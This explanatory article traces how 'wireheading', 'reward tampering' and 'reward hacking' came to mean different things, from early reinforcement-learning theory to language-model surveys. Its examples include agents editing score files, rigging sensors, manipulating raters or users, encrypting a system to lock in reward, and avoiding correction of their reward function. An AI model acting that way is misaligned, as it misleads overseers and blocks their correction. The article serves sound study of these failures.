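# How "wireheading" and "reward tampering" changed meaning in language-model research

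## How a reward signal is produced and where it can go wrong

"Wireheading" originally meant stimulating the brain's pleasure centres with an electric current, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers borrowed the word. Before language models became the main subject of AI safety research, researchers used both "wireheading" and "reward tampering" for cases where a machine that learns from a numerical reward gains control of the process that produces it, so that its reward can rise even if it doesn't do its task. "Reward hacking" is a broader term for getting reward in unintended ways. Researchers who work on language models draw the boundaries between these terms in different places. Much of the disagreement is over which part of the reward-producing process a behaviour must affect for each term to apply.

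### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that links situations to actions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching at random. Over many episodes, training moves its policy towards heating the room when it is cold and not when it is warm.

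In a language model, the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the training update changes the network's parameters. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the earliest update rules, REINFORCE. The algorithm samples several responses to a prompt, scores each, and subtracts a baseline, commonly an estimate of the expected score. The update makes responses that score above the baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable. A response *a* to a prompt *s* contributes (R(*s*, *a*) − b(*s*)) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) to the update, where R is the reward, b the baseline and π the probability under the policy. With a baseline of 5, a response that scores 7 gets a weight of +2 and one that scores 3 gets −2.

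This rule does not take into account how the number was produced, so a 7 for good work and a 7 from a scoring fault have the same effect on training. Saying that an agent "maximises reward" therefore describes the direction in which training pushes it, and whether the trained network itself aims at reward is a separate question.

The designers have to make the reward match what they want. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and may find a way to take them even if it loses the game. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent actually receives.

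In a simulation, researchers can record both the reward an agent observes and a hidden reward that stands for the designers' intent. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, where language models played small grid puzzles in text form. In a puzzle about watering tomatoes, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden one, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. This is good evidence that the two rewards can differ within a single run. It is weak evidence that a model was pursuing the observed reward, because the prompts explained neither the goal nor the reward, and some failures may reflect guesswork. When the researchers told the Qwen model the goal of a different puzzle, its hidden score there rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They also trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, and the gap between the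 two rewards widened.

### The reward process, link by link

The reward process is everything that turns what a system did into the number it is trained on. It starts with a result in the world, such as a warmer room or a finished summary. A sensor or a human rater then has to register that result, and an error here carries through to every later step. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which people watched a simulated claw through a camera and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so raters who were correctly looking for a grasp thought they saw one.

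The grader then assigns the score. It may be a person (often the rater), a program such as a suite of software tests, or a learned model. A grader can have perfect information and still reward the wrong thing, as the chess program's would if it counted captured pieces. The score is stored in memory or in a file until the learning algorithm reads it and performs the update. The path that carries the score from the grader to the learning algorithm is the reward channel.

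Everitt and colleagues point out that the grader is typically a program on a nearby computer, whose source code and output could be altered. They cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable enough agent could use such a bug to set its score directly.

In the textbook theory presented in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily counts as its environment. The computation of reward always belongs there, because it defines the agent's task and so must lie "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a reasonable convention for setting up a problem, but it does not prevent an agent from changing the reward on a real computer. If the agent's actions can alter the score file, the convention no longer describes the system, yet the update rule works exactly as before.

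### Training from human feedback

Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, so reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a grader on people's choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, applied this method to Reddit posts, starting with a language model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries.

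The researchers first showed hired raters pairs of summaries of the same post and asked which was better. The dataset they released holds 64,832 such comparisons. They then trained a reward model, a second neural network that takes a post *x* and a summary *y* and returns a number, r(*x*, *y*). For each pair, training lowers −log σ(r(*x*, preferred) − r(*x*, rejected)), where σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The difference between two scores thus predicts which summary a person would choose. A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring summary, and a two-point lead to an 88% chance.

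In the last step, the reward model replaces the raters. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the update raises or lowers the probability of similar summaries. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, partly to keep its output similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation, the figure was 43%. But when the researchers relaxed the penalty and optimised harder against an early reward model, people's ratings of the summaries rose and then fell, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preferences. The reward model is an estimate of the raters' judgements, which only imperfectly reflect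 what the designers want. In this project, raters agreed with the researchers' choices 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

### Scores for text and scores for actions

The score r(*x*, *y*) depends only on a prompt and a response. The prompt comes from a dataset, and the response ends the episode without affecting which prompt comes next. Lambert lists this among the main departures from standard reinforcement learning. The older theory described an agent that takes many actions in a world and changes that world as it goes. According to Everitt and colleagues, tampering can arise in this second arrangement, when the agent acts in the same environment in which its rewards are computed.

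A model that can only send text to a frozen grader, one that no longer learns, can exploit the grader's judgement by producing text the grader overrates. However capable the model is, it cannot change the stored score directly, because the system gives it no access to where the score is kept.

An agent that uses tools can sometimes change what its reward is computed from. Zhang and colleagues divide an agent's outputs into text, which does not change the environment, and structured actions, which can query a tool or modify the environment directly. Training has moved towards structured actions. *Agent-R1* (2025), which presents a framework for such training, notes that earlier recipes were developed for single responses or short reasoning traces, whereas newer ones train a model over many rounds of interaction with tools. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement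 Learning* (2026), reward arrives only at the end of a run and consists mainly of a check that the agent completed its task. Such a check often has to inspect files that the agent was free to change. Whether the agent can also change the check, or the place where its result is stored, depends on permissions, which engineers can set incorrectly.

Text and action are harder to separate in practice than in the formalism. Code is text, but it acts on the grading machine when a test program runs it. Text also influences the people who read it, and their later judgements may be used to train the next grader.

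### One summariser, five ways to a higher score

Suppose a company trains a model to summarise news articles. Raters compare summaries, a reward model learns from their choices how to score them, and a script writes each score to a file that the learning algorithm reads. True quality, the mark out of ten that the designers would give after careful reading, represents the intended reward. The score in the file is the observed reward. The summariser starts at 5 on both. All the numbers are invented.

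| Case | What the summariser does | True quality | Score | Link affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Writes an average summary | 5 | 5 | None |
| 1 | Writes better | 7 | 7 | None; the work itself improves |
| 2 | Writes longer | 5 | 7 | Grader |
| 3 | Flatters the rater | 4 | 8 | Rater, and the grader trained on the rater's choices |
| 4 | Changes what the rater will approve later | 4 | 5 at first, 9 later | Rater over time, and so the next grader |
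| 5 | Edits the score file | 1 | 10 | Stored score |

Case 1 is the behaviour the company wants. In case 2, the summariser pads. Its reward model has learned to favour length, like the one Stiennon and colleagues built, so the extra sentences raise the score by two points without adding new information. With a baseline of 5, both cases have a weight of +2, so the learning algorithm treats them the same way.

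In case 3, the prompt mentions that the reader opposes a planned bypass, and the summary makes the article sound more hostile to the bypass than it is. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use "sycophancy" for seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They found that people sometimes prefer a wrong answer that agrees with them to a correction, and that reward models trained on people's choices sometimes do the same. Such a reward model gives flattery a high score even when no person is reading. Cases 2 and 3 can both happen when a model only outputs text to a frozen grader. They are examples of specification gaming, in which the reward process runs as built and the system earns a high score in an unintended way.

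In case 4, the summariser drops the article's caveats and adds remarks saying that good summaries don't hedge. At first this doesn't raise its score. Some weeks later, the raters have come to agree, the company retrains the reward model on their new choices, and the same summaries score 9. This is feedback tampering, which means influencing the people or data the grader learns from. It doesn't require tools, but it works only if the grader keeps learning.

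Ordinary training on single summaries would not reinforce the early remarks, because the weight on them is zero when they appear. For that to happen, the later score has to count towards the earlier action, or the remarks have to earn reward immediately for some other reason. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points on Bob's first exposure, because he dislikes it, and gains 100 on each later one, because by then he approves. Influencing him therefore produces a net gain from the third step onwards. Shortening the horizon over which training adds up reward removes that incentive, but not every incentive of this kind. Clickbait gets the next click and loses the user's trust only afterwards, so a one-step horizon favours it.

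Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced something close to case 4 in simulation. Their chatbot advised users who were unsure about taking a harmful step, such as trying a drug. Users who took the step then had a good experience and could rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Training taught the chatbot to leave out the drawbacks, and more users took the step. Another language model simulated the users, and the researchers had built in the link between harm and good ratings, a set-up they call unrealistic. The result shows that training can find a harmful way to raise ratings where one exists, but not how often one exists with real users.

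Case 4 also makes it less clear what the "true quality" column should measure. The 4 in the table is a score by the standard that the designers and raters originally shared. If the raters now sincerely prefer summaries without caveats, someone has to decide whose standard counts, and Carroll and colleagues argue that mathematics alone may not settle that question.

In case 5, the summariser has a tool that can write to the company's disk. It submits a nearly blank page and changes its entry in the score file to 10. This is wireheading in the narrow sense of setting one's own reward signal directly. The reward model may have correctly given the page a 1, but the learning algorithm receives the 10 instead. A better reward model would narrow the gap in cases 2 and 3 but wouldn't help in case 5, where the remedy is to prevent the summariser from changing the file.

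## What the two terms meant before language models

### From rats to machines

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a bar to send an electric current through a wire into their own brains. An animal has to sense food before finding it rewarding, but the current skipped that step. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats quickly became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep, and people with electrodes in their brains have shown similar effects. The noun "wirehead" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's stories, it means a person with an implant that feeds current to the brain's pleasure centre.

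The experimenters had wired up the bar that gave the rats their shortcut. AI researchers worried about a machine that would find or build such a shortcut for itself.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "wireheading" for two different failures. In one, a mind with a counter that records how many goals it has achieved comes to treat raising the counter as its real goal, and fills whole solar systems with memory to hold ever larger numbers. Yudkowsky thought it was a fallacy that every mind must end up this way. He argued that if a signal of success always displaced success itself, a belief about the signal should then displace the signal, and so on with no obvious stopping point. He also considered a planning system that judges possible futures by its current goals. Such a system would rate a future with a huge counter and unmet goals as bad, and would treat pursuing the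 counter in place of those goals as a design flaw to avoid.

His other example was a real case from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented its own rules of thumb and gave each a score for its worth. One rule's score rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat eventually found that whenever Eurisko produced a promising conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. He fixed the problem by moving a small part of the program into protected code that the rules could not modify.

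Eurisko's rule falsified the record of who had discovered what, and Eurisko gave it credit based on that record. The rule did not set its own score, so Yudkowsky's "wireheading" already covered more than setting a reward directly. He described the general problem as systems damaging their own goals or producing content that exploits the goal system.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, also expected advanced systems to resist wireheading. A utility function rates how good an outcome is, and he predicted that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification and the systems that measure utility from corruption. Like Yudkowsky's argument about comparing futures, this applies to a system that rates outcomes in the world. A standard reinforcement learner maximises a number it receives, so it would be expected to tamper with the source of that number rather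 than protect it.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out what several kinds of ideal agent would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. They based the agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs up every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying how a design would behave without practical limits on learning and planning.

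Their "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before receiving them. If the environment produces an observation *o*ᵉ, the agent receives *o* = *d*(*a*, *o*ᵉ), where *a* is its action and *d* is a program that the agent writes as part of that action. At the start, *d* leaves observations unchanged.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, here a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Whether it does so depends on P, the probability it assigns to the box existing. Let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. The expected reward from using the box is more than P × 1. The expected reward from leaving it alone is less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes full reward in every world without a box. When P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), the first quantity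 is larger than the second, so the agent uses the box, though it may also do so at a lower P. This threshold is about 67% for an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 and about 91% for one that expects 0.9.

Agents without a reward signal could have the same problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which succeeds when its observations match a goal, uses the box to produce those observations. Their prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input, uses the box to make its inputs predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, does not use the box constantly, because the box hides the environment from it.

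The reinforcement learner can fake its reward and still see everything else. This matters in a further version of the model, where the environment can alter the agent's code. The agent gets perfect reward for as long as its code survives, and Ring and Orseau showed that in a simple case its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only task is to survive. According to AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles, a wireheaded AI might be harmless if it stopped acting, but dangerous if it acted to prevent people from ending its wireheading.

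Ring and Orseau called the shortcut a "short-circuit" and compared it to human drug use. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, called the reinforcement learner's use of the delusion box a "precise analogy" to the 1954 rat experiment, and proposed extending the word "wireheading" to agents that have no reward signal. He thought agents could avoid wireheading if their utility depended on their model of the world. He said he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that addiction would stop him valuing his health and family.

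This is close to Yudkowsky's 2001 argument, and it is consistent with Ring and Orseau's result because the two concern different designs. Yudkowsky had also argued, as the wiki entry *Delusion Box* notes, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. But it wasn't clear that anyone could build the safer design. In a survey accepted for publication in 2013, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for self-improving systems above a certain capacity, even though many people believed such systems would choose not to wirehead.

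### A chess player with access to its reward sensor

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to design an agent that would not interfere with its reward signal. Their running example is a chess-playing agent that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but they argued that a sufficiently intelligent one will realise it can modify its sensors to always report the maximum reward.

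In their model, a judge looks at the board and issues an inner reward that reflects the true value of the position. The observed reward is *r* = *d*(inner reward), where *d* now describes any change to the signal on its way to the agent. Normally *d* leaves the inner reward unchanged, but if the agent has rigged its sensor, *d* returns 1 regardless of the inner reward.

An agent that maximises a utility function over board positions gains nothing from rigging the sensor, but its designers have to write that function by hand, which is hard for a goal such as making people happy. Everitt and Hutter instead had the agent treat reward as evidence about a utility function it doesn't yet know. They allowed an action only if the agent's predicted probability for each reward matched the probability implied by its beliefs about the true utility function. Suppose the possible rewards are −1, 0 and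 1, and the agent has no idea which positions are wins, so its beliefs about utility imply a one-third chance of a reward of 1. If it is certain that a rigged sensor will show 1, its prediction doesn't match that one-third chance, and the rule forbids rigging the sensor.

Everitt and Hutter proved that this rule removes the incentive to wirehead, assuming that the agent's two sets of beliefs agree whenever nobody has interfered with the signal. They left open how to build an agent that reliably meets this condition.

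The paper's use of "wireheading" was again broader than its chess example. Everitt and Hutter described the problem as agents "subverting evidence or reward". They warned that an agent that infers its goal by watching people might alter its own sensory input so that the evidence pointed to a goal easier to satisfy. They called this wireheading too, although such an agent has no reward signal to seize.

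### Wireheading becomes one kind of reward hacking

The same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) called reward hacking "a generalization of the wireheading problem". It described reward hacking as what happens when an objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent".

Amodei and colleagues' main example is an office-cleaning robot. If it earns reward for seeing no messes, it may close its eyes. Bleach use normally goes with clean floors, but if the robot is rewarded for how much bleach it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain. They list six sources of such problems, including rewards based on incomplete observation, bugs in complicated systems, and measures that stop tracking the goal once an agent optimises them hard.

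"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists six sources of reward hacking and discusses wireheading under the last, "environmental embedding". An agent that can act broadly enough could interfere with the device that computes its reward and give itself a high reward "by fiat". For example, an agent playing a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts the score.

Amodei and colleagues found this especially worrying when a human is in the reward loop, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Coercing a rater involves no wire or stored number, so the sense that became standard with this paper already included acting on people.

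The six headings sort causes of reward hacking, and one behaviour can have more than one cause. An agent gets a false reading whether it closes its eyes or tampers with a score sensor. Amodei and colleagues put closing the eyes under incomplete observation and tampering with the sensor under wireheading. But they also imagined the cleaning robot disabling its own vision, which could reasonably go under either heading.

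### Everitt drops the word

Two years later, Everitt and Hutter (2018) proposed a more systematic scheme in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. They credited the philosopher Toby Ord with the initial idea of structuring the different types of "wireheading". Their scheme classifies cases by which part of the process has gone wrong and whether the agent corrupted it or the designers specified it badly.

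They called direct interference with the reward variable "the quintessential wireheading problem". In their example, an automated system administrator is monitoring a suspicious program and notices that a value in the computer's memory is almost perfectly correlated with its own reward. It finds that changing the value raises its reward far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the system with a secret key so that nobody can lower the reward again. They wrote that corrupting the reward function, the program that calculates the reward, offered further opportunities for "wireheading", this time putting the word in quotation marks. Corrupting the function can do more lasting damage because it affects later rewards as well as the current one.

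A misspecified reward function was a separate problem. In the video game CoastRunners, a trained agent was supposed to win a boat race, but it got more points by circling and repeatedly hitting the same targets. Everitt and Hutter classed this as misspecification because the agent had not corrupted anything.

Their 2019 successor to this report put "reward tampering" in its title. That November, Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* (2019) proposed a definition based on manipulating a narrow measurement channel. Everitt replied in a comment that he had recently "moved away from the wireheading terminology". He now used "reward hacking", or "reward corruption", for any case where the observed reward differs from true performance, and divided it into two types. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes its reward, and in reward tampering it modifies that process.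 Tampering could affect the reward function, the observations, or the preferences of a user who gives feedback.

Everitt's reason was clarity. A reader can guess what "reward function tampering" means, and how it differs from "observation tampering", without looking up a definition. The earlier uses of "wireheading" show that a reader can't reliably guess its meaning in the same way.

Other writers kept the term "wireheading". *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) classified types of wireheading in agents that can modify their own internal parts. The Next Web (2021) used the term more loosely, comparing the circling boat in CoastRunners to Olds's rats and reporting that some AI researchers call what they have in common "wireheading". In Everitt's scheme, the boat was gaming its reward, because it only steered and the game counted its points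 as programmed.

### Reward tampering defined

In the 2021 revision of the tampering paper, Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna say that reward tampering concerns "inappropriate agent influence on the reward process itself", and they explicitly exclude gaming a reward function. Later researchers often treat the definitions in this revision as the narrow sense.

"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" divides tampering into two main types. Reward-function tampering is improper influence on the program that turns information about the world into a reward. It includes altering the program's code or output, which the paper notes others sometimes call wireheading. It also includes feedback tampering, which in this paper covers interfering with updates to the program. Input tampering leaves the program alone and corrupts the information it receives. For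 example, a self-driving car would be tampering with its input if it found a bug in its satellite-navigation receiver that made it appear to have arrived, and then stopped driving.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward-function tampering with a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. The reward the agent observes is

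R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in goal area),

where each θ is either +1 or −1. The settings start out the wrong way round, with −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. If the agent visits a square marked "user", the user corrects both. But the board also has a square for each setting, and the agent can flip a setting by standing on its square.

Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. The table shows the reward per step once the objects are in place.

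| What the agent does | θ_diamond | θ_rock | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then delivers the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Flips the diamond setting and delivers everything | +1 | +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward will choose the last option. Everitt and colleagues count both the second and the third as tampering.

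### Why the designer's intentions matter

A full description of the board and its rewards does not necessarily show which actions are tampering. The standard description is a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the actions, the chance that each action leads to each new state, and the reward in each state. The gridworld can be described this way if the state includes the two settings as well as the positions of the rocks and diamonds. The rule that links states to rewards then never changes, and standing on the diamond setting's square is just a move that leads to a state with a higher reward, like pushing a diamond.

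To identify tampering, Everitt and colleagues also have to interpret some part of the environment as the reward function and know the conditions under which the designers expected that function to match what they wanted. In the gridworld, the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't visit the squares that hold the settings. The agent tampers if it influences the reward function by breaking one of these conditions.

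Visiting the user also changes the reward function, but it isn't tampering, because the designers meant the correction to happen. Avoiding the user is tampering, even though the agent leaves both settings unchanged. If the designers had provided the diamond setting as a control for the agent, flipping it would be allowed. Telling whether the agent tampered therefore requires knowing what the designers intended, even with a complete record of the agent's moves.

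The definition does not depend on the agent's intentions, however. Everitt and colleagues call tampering an instrumental goal if the agent can tamper and doing so would raise the observed reward. They draw diagrams of cause and effect, and look for a path from the agent's action, through the reward function, to a later reward. If there is no such path, the agent has no incentive to tamper, but finding one shows only that the incentive may exist. They leave open whether an agent would need advanced causal reasoning to exploit the opportunity.

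The gridworld also complicates the earlier predictions that advanced systems would resist wireheading. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that judge future outcomes by their current reward function, as Yudkowsky had suggested a mind would. Such an agent has no reason to flip the diamond setting just to collect a higher reward later. But if it also foresees that a corrected reward function would change how it acts, it will avoid the user and go on gathering rocks. Omohundro predicted this behaviour, in which a system protects its utility function from modification, and under the 2021 definition it is a form of tampering. A variant that plans as if its current reward function will always guide its actions has no reason to avoid the user, and in the example it ends up gathering diamonds.

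### Where the narrow definition becomes less clear

Whether something counts as input tampering also depends on the designers' expectations. A reward function relies on a relationship between its input and what matters for the task. That relationship can vary in acceptable ways, for instance when a robot turns its head. The agent tampers with the input if it pushes the relationship outside the range the designers intended.

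In another version of the gridworld, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It sees four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fakes and then going to the goal, which is clearly not what the designers intended. The cleaning robot that shuts its eyes is harder to classify. It is gaming a poorly chosen reward if the designers expected it to look away sometimes, but it has tampered with the input if they assumed that its camera would always show the room.

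Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap here. They exclude gaming from reward tampering but later describe input tampering as "a specific variety of gaming" in which false input makes the reward function give the wrong reward. The two statements are compatible if the exclusion covers only gaming that leaves the inputs intact, as in the boat race, but they do not state this explicitly. The distinction between gaming and tampering is therefore clearer when an agent rewrites its reward function than when it manipulates the function's inputs.

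The paper most often associated with the narrow sense of tampering, by Everitt and colleagues, also allowed for a system that raises its reward by changing how people feel, without touching its code or its stored score. Its main real-world example is a hypothesis, attributed to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that social-media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". Everitt and colleagues consider this a case of present-day systems already tampering with their reward process if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms' intended task is to provide useful content. They offer no evidence for the hypothesis, and the second condition would not hold for a company that wanted only likes.

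## How language-model papers widened the terms

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods that model cause and effect, keeps Everitt and colleagues' divisions. It lists wireheading, feedback tampering and input tampering as three kinds of reward tampering. In each, the agent changes some part of the reward process.

Researchers who trained chatbots more often worried about ordinary text that a learned grader scored too highly. They usually called this "reward hacking", or "overoptimisation" when further training against the grader raised a model's scores but lowered the quality of its text.

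### Ten works compared

Researchers applied the wider term "reward hacking" to padding early. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) plotted the scores of 4,000 answers and found that longer ones tended to score higher. They treated this as a problem of reward gaming and gave "reward hacking" as another name for it. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used the term a little more broadly. They call the reward model's own preference for length a form of reward hacking, so the term covers a fault in the reward model as well as a language model's exploitation of it.

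Papers began to link sycophancy to reward hacking at about the same time. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes sycophancy as a "basic form of reward hacking". The survey *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) says only that sycophancy "may be related to reward hacking". In their 2025 survey of agentic reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues describe the mechanism behind sycophancy as a form of "reward hacking", in which an agent exploits a reward model that has learned raters' preference for validation. They also use the term for an agent that adopts a malicious outside tool or bypasses a safety protocol because doing so earns more reward.

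Other works put padding and flattery under one heading. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) does this and adds reward tampering as "a special case". *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) traces both behaviours to flawed reward models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, April 2026) is the broadest survey, covering behaviours from wordy answers to agents rewriting their own tests.

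Some language-model papers still use "wireheading." Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, reserve the term for manipulating the measurement of reward. They studied this by letting models grade their own work.

| Work | Term | Definition, in its own words | Behaviour covered | Did the model alter the reward process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues, 2022 | Reward tampering | "tamper with this function" | Rewriting reward code, influencing users who train the grader, manipulating inputs | Yes |
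| *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, 2023 | Reward hacking | "in order to look favorable" | Repeating a user's wrong answer | No |
| Shen and colleagues, 2023 | Reward gaming or reward hacking | "low-quality outputs while still receiving high rewards" | Longer answers | No |
| *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models*, 2024 | Sycophancy | "may be related to reward hacking" | Following a user's view against the facts | No |
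| *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, 2025 | Reward hacking | "exploits flaws or ambiguities in the reward function" | Sycophancy, overlong answers, tampering | Only in tampering |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Reward hacking | "exploits flaws in the trained reward model" | Longer answers, favoured formats such as lists | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Reward hacking | "exploit the reward model" | Sycophancy, unsafe use of tools | Not in sycophancy |
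| Africa and Ting, 2025 | Wireheading | "manipulating the measurement process itself" | Inflating one's own grades | It supplied its own score, as the set-up allowed |
| Fein and colleagues, 2026 | Reward hacking | "optimizing an imperfect proxy reward function" | Length, overconfidence, sycophancy | No |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Reward hacking | "actively degrading or bypassing the intended objective" | Padding, sycophancy, invented reasoning, rewritten tests, tampering | Only in some cases |

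The table is a sample, so it can't show how common each usage is. It also doesn't show a steady drift toward broader meanings, since the clearest statement that sycophancy is reward hacking dates from 2023 and a narrow definition of wireheading appeared as late as November 2025.

### What happened to the two older terms

None of the definitions in the table includes flattery or padding under "wireheading" or "reward tampering", although a common claim is that language-model researchers began using the terms this way. The older terms are linked to those behaviours less directly, mainly through lists of synonyms and loose phrasing.

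The clearest list is in the April 2026 survey. Wang and colleagues name reward tampering, along with specification gaming and several other terms, among "synonymous or closely related concepts". Anyone who took "synonymous" literally could substitute "reward tampering" for "reward hacking" in a sentence about long answers. But the same survey goes on to sort reward hacking into four levels:

- **Feature level:** exploiting surface traits that go with high scores, such as length, politeness and agreement.
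- **Representation level:** taking shortcuts that look like proper work, such as inventing a chain of reasoning for a guessed answer.
- **Evaluator level:** exploiting the blind spots of a particular judge, for instance with text designed to trigger its approval.
- **Environment level:** changing the tests, logs, tools or observations on which the score depends.

The survey places reward tampering at the environment level and padding and sycophancy mainly at the feature level, so "closely related" better describes how it uses the terms.

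Researchers still draw the boundary between reward hacking and wireheading or tampering in different places. Wang and colleagues put "camera-angle hacks" at the environment level, alongside tampering. Africa and Ting, however, use the simulated claw that only appeared to grasp a ball as an example of reward hacking, which they contrast with wireheading.

Africa and Ting define wireheading narrowly, but they also describe it more loosely as raising reward without improving the work itself, which would include padding. They argue that wireheading may be hard to see in language models, because a model might learn response patterns that inflate its evaluation scores without improving quality. This comes closest to applying the older term directly to padding, though they don't mention padding by name. The Next Web's 2021 article, which used "wireheading" for a boat circling in a video game, is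 a more obvious case of loose usage, but it wasn't about language models.

Flattery could also be classed as feedback tampering because it influences the people who supply ratings, although researchers disagree about whether influencing a person is tampering at all. On the whole, "reward hacking" came to cover more behaviours in these texts, including tampering. There is much less evidence in them that "wireheading" acquired a new standard meaning.

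"Reward hacking" could take in so much partly because common definitions of it compare only two quantities. Wang and colleagues write the gap between them as

Δ(*x*, *y*) = r\*(*x*, *y*) − r̃(*x*, *y*),

where r\* is the true reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, and r̃ is the reward used in training. They describe padding, sycophancy, unfaithful reasoning and tampering with the evaluator as different ways of exploiting this gap. In the invented summariser example, padding produces a gap of 5 − 7 = −2, and editing the score file produces 1 − 10 = −9. The second gap is larger, but neither number shows whether the summariser left the reward process alone or overwrote its result.

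Wang and colleagues follow a 2022 formalisation by Skalse and colleagues, in which true performance must fall as training pushes the reward up. Read strictly, this definition excludes some padding. The padded summary's true quality stayed at 5, so it would not qualify unless the designers also counted the reader's wasted time. Yet the survey treats exploiting style, and length above all, as the most common form of reward hacking.

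### How longer answers earn higher scores

A reward model picks up a preference for length from the comparisons people make. In a public dataset of paired chatbot answers used by Zhao and colleagues, people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. If a reward model's only input were which answer was longer, it would minimize the standard training loss by scoring the longer answer ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32 points, higher, because that lead corresponds to a 58% chance of being preferred. A real reward model also takes the words as input, but length is easy to detect and helps somewhat in predicting the raters' choices.

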